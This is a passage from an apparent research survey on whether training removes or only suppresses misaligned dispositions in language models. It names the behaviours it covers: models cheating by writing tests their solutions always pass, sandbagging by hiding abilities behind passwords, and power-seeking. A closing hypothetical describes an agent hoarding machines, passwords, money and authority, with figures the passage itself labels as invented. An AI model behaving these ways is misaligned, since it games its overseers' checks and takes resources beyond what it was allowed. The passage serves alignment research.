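| Phi-4-mini, never able to edit tests in training | 2.5% | 15.2% |
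| Llama-3.2-3B, no penalty | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, shortcut penalty | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, never able to edit tests in training | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The penalty restored most of the honest problem-solving, but the models still cheated far more often than models that never had the opportunity to learn to cheat. A penalty based on another model's reading of each attempt did nearly as well, with cheating rates of 31.6% and 23.6%, so using activations instead of text gave only a modest advantage.

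Working on activations doesn't always give an advantage. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared training for consistent answers with training for consistent activations. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, training on answers protected better against jailbreaks, while training on activations caused almost no extra refusals of harmless requests.

### Whether the disposition returns

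Carauleanu and colleagues and Wu and Tang measured behavior in the models as they stood when training ended, which cannot distinguish suppression from removal. The difference matters because a behavior that has stopped can return, as it did in Wu and Tang's runs without a penalty. The models tried to cheat from the start, failed because they wrote tests that their own solutions could not pass, and switched to honest attempts after about 10 steps. At around step 25, they went back to cheating, this time with tests that always passed. A researcher who had stopped at step 20 might have concluded that the tendency was fading. The models returned to cheating sooner when Wu and Tang limited the reward that honest solutions could earn.

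*BLOCK-EM* comes closest to a durability test of activation-level training against a disposition. The penalty still worked after one pass through the data, but when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the same fine-tuning, misalignment gradually came back, even with a strong penalty. Freezing all the layers after the penalized one did not prevent this. Replacing the activations at the penalized layer with those of the original model eliminated the misalignment, so the cause lay at that layer or earlier. A new search found other features at that layer that could produce the same behavior, and penalizing these as well kept misalignment lower, so the misalignment had apparently returned through features the original penalty did not cover. The method tries to prevent a disposition from forming, so the experiment does not show whether a disposition would return after training had removed it.

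The most direct relearning tests come from work that targets model outputs. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built models that cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hints at a wrong answer, and others with emergent misalignment. After suppressing the behavior, they trained the models further, either on the data that had caused it or on ordinary reasoning problems. Their method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning that starts partway through a bad answer, so the model has to learn to recover. In a 20-billion-parameter model, PEARL lowered the rate at which hints overturned correct answers from 70.3% to 2.0%, while fine-tuning on good answers lowered it to 5.9%.

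The behavior also returned least after PEARL in most settings, and PEARL's advantage was clearest for emergent misalignment. In a smaller model that cheated on hints, however, the effect of simple fine-tuning on good answers lasted longer than PEARL's under heavy retraining. PEARL does not act directly on activations, so durable suppression of a disposition may not require LAT or rerouting, though the main comparison included neither method.

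Other results suggest that when fine-tuning instills a disposition, the opposite disposition often remains intact. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that models which had stopped admitting ignorance after fine-tuning started doing so again within a few steps of further training. This is good for honesty, but a bad disposition could return in the same way. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), retraining a model that had become misaligned through insecure code reduced the activity of a "toxic persona" feature, but the activity did not fall all the way back to its original level when the retraining data concerned health instead of code.

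The available experiment on sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by deliberately performing badly, is the password experiment described earlier. It used rerouting to make the hidden ability harder to recover, and did not try to remove the tendency to hide it.

No one seems to have published an experiment that gives a model a drive for power, removes it with LAT, rerouting or tamper-resistant training, and then tests whether the model can relearn it. The closest is in *Representation Engineering* (2023), which trained low-rank adapters to move Llama-2 chat models' activations away from power-seeking. In 30 MACHIAVELLI games, the average power score fell from 106.2 to 100.0 for the 7B model and from 105.4 to 99.9 for the 13B model, while the models earned about as much reward as before. These are small reductions in whatever tendency the models already had, and the paper did not test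 whether the models could relearn it. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) still listed control over the goals of language model agents as a possible application.

An experiment by Sharma and Trivedi shows that ordinary alignment training can fail to teach a model's later layers to correct a tendency to seek power. They ran chat models on questions about seeking power, but replaced the activations at one layer with those of the corresponding base model. As they moved the replacement to deeper layers, most of the models came to choose power more than 60% of the time, even though the later layers still had their fine-tuned weights. The exception, Qwen2.5-14B, kept choosing the aligned answer about 70% of the time. The experiment does not prove that the chat models had retained the tendency, because the base model's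 activations may themselves carry it.

### Removing resource-seeking from an agent

Suppose an agent runs data-processing jobs on rented computers. During reinforcement learning, it kept spare machines after each job, which made later jobs faster, so it learned to rent more than it needed. It now also collects passwords, money and authority over other agents. A developer who wanted to claim that training had removed this tendency would need three things.

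To build the training data, the developer would collect pairs of continuations from the same situation, one in which the agent takes what the job requires and one in which it takes more. Training would cover machines and passwords, and testing would cover money and authority, to check whether the agent had lost the general disposition or only stopped hoarding the resources it was trained on. The retain set would include jobs that really need a lot, such as 20 machines, because otherwise an agent could pass the tests by never asking for much.

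The developer would also need a second copy of the model for comparison, trained on the same jobs but with spare machines taken away after each job, so that hoarding them never helped.

With targeted LAT, the search would perturb the residual stream while the agent reads the job and reasons about it, before it makes a request. The excessive request would be the harmful completion and the modest one the harmless completion. With rerouting, the developer would target the difference in activations between excessive and legitimate requests of the same size, much like the subtraction that Meek and colleagues used. This would be better than displacing the activations behind large requests in general, because legitimate large requests would share many of them. Some episodes should begin after the agent has taken too much, as in PEARL, so that it learns to give the surplus back.

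In the relearning test, the developer would retrain the treated agent and the twin in three ways: on ordinary programming data, on a few demonstrations of hoarding machines, and by reinforcement learning with the original reward. After the demonstrations, the developer would measure whether the agents also collect money and authority, because *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few good demonstrations from one restricted domain were often enough to recover hidden abilities. The developer would need to run each kind of retraining several times and at several learning rates.

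The following invented figures show the share of episodes in which each agent takes more than it needs, with the original agent at 60%.

| Retraining steps with the original reward | Treated agent | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4% |
| 50 | 45% | 10% |
| 500 | 58% | 52% |

Before retraining, the treated agent appears to hoard as little as the twin. After 50 steps, it has recovered 40 of the 55 points it had lost, a recovery fraction of 0.73, while the twin has gained 6 points. This indicates that the treatment suppressed the tendency to hoard rather than removing it. A test at 500 steps alone would have missed this, because by then training on the reward had made the twin hoard too.

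The results would support a claim of removal only if the two columns stayed close throughout all three kinds of retraining, for all four resources, and the treated agent did as well as the twin on jobs that need many machines. The test would also need many episodes. If an agent takes too much in none of 300 episodes, its true rate could still be about 1%, which is a lot for an agent that runs thousands of jobs a day.

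The twin is easier to produce here than for knowledge from pretraining, because the developer only has to repeat the reinforcement learning. But a twin trained without spare machines may become better at working with few machines, which would make it slower to learn hoarding for reasons unrelated to the disposition. If some of the tendency came from pretraining, the twin would have it too, so a match between the treated model and the twin would show only that the treatment had removed what reinforcement learning added.
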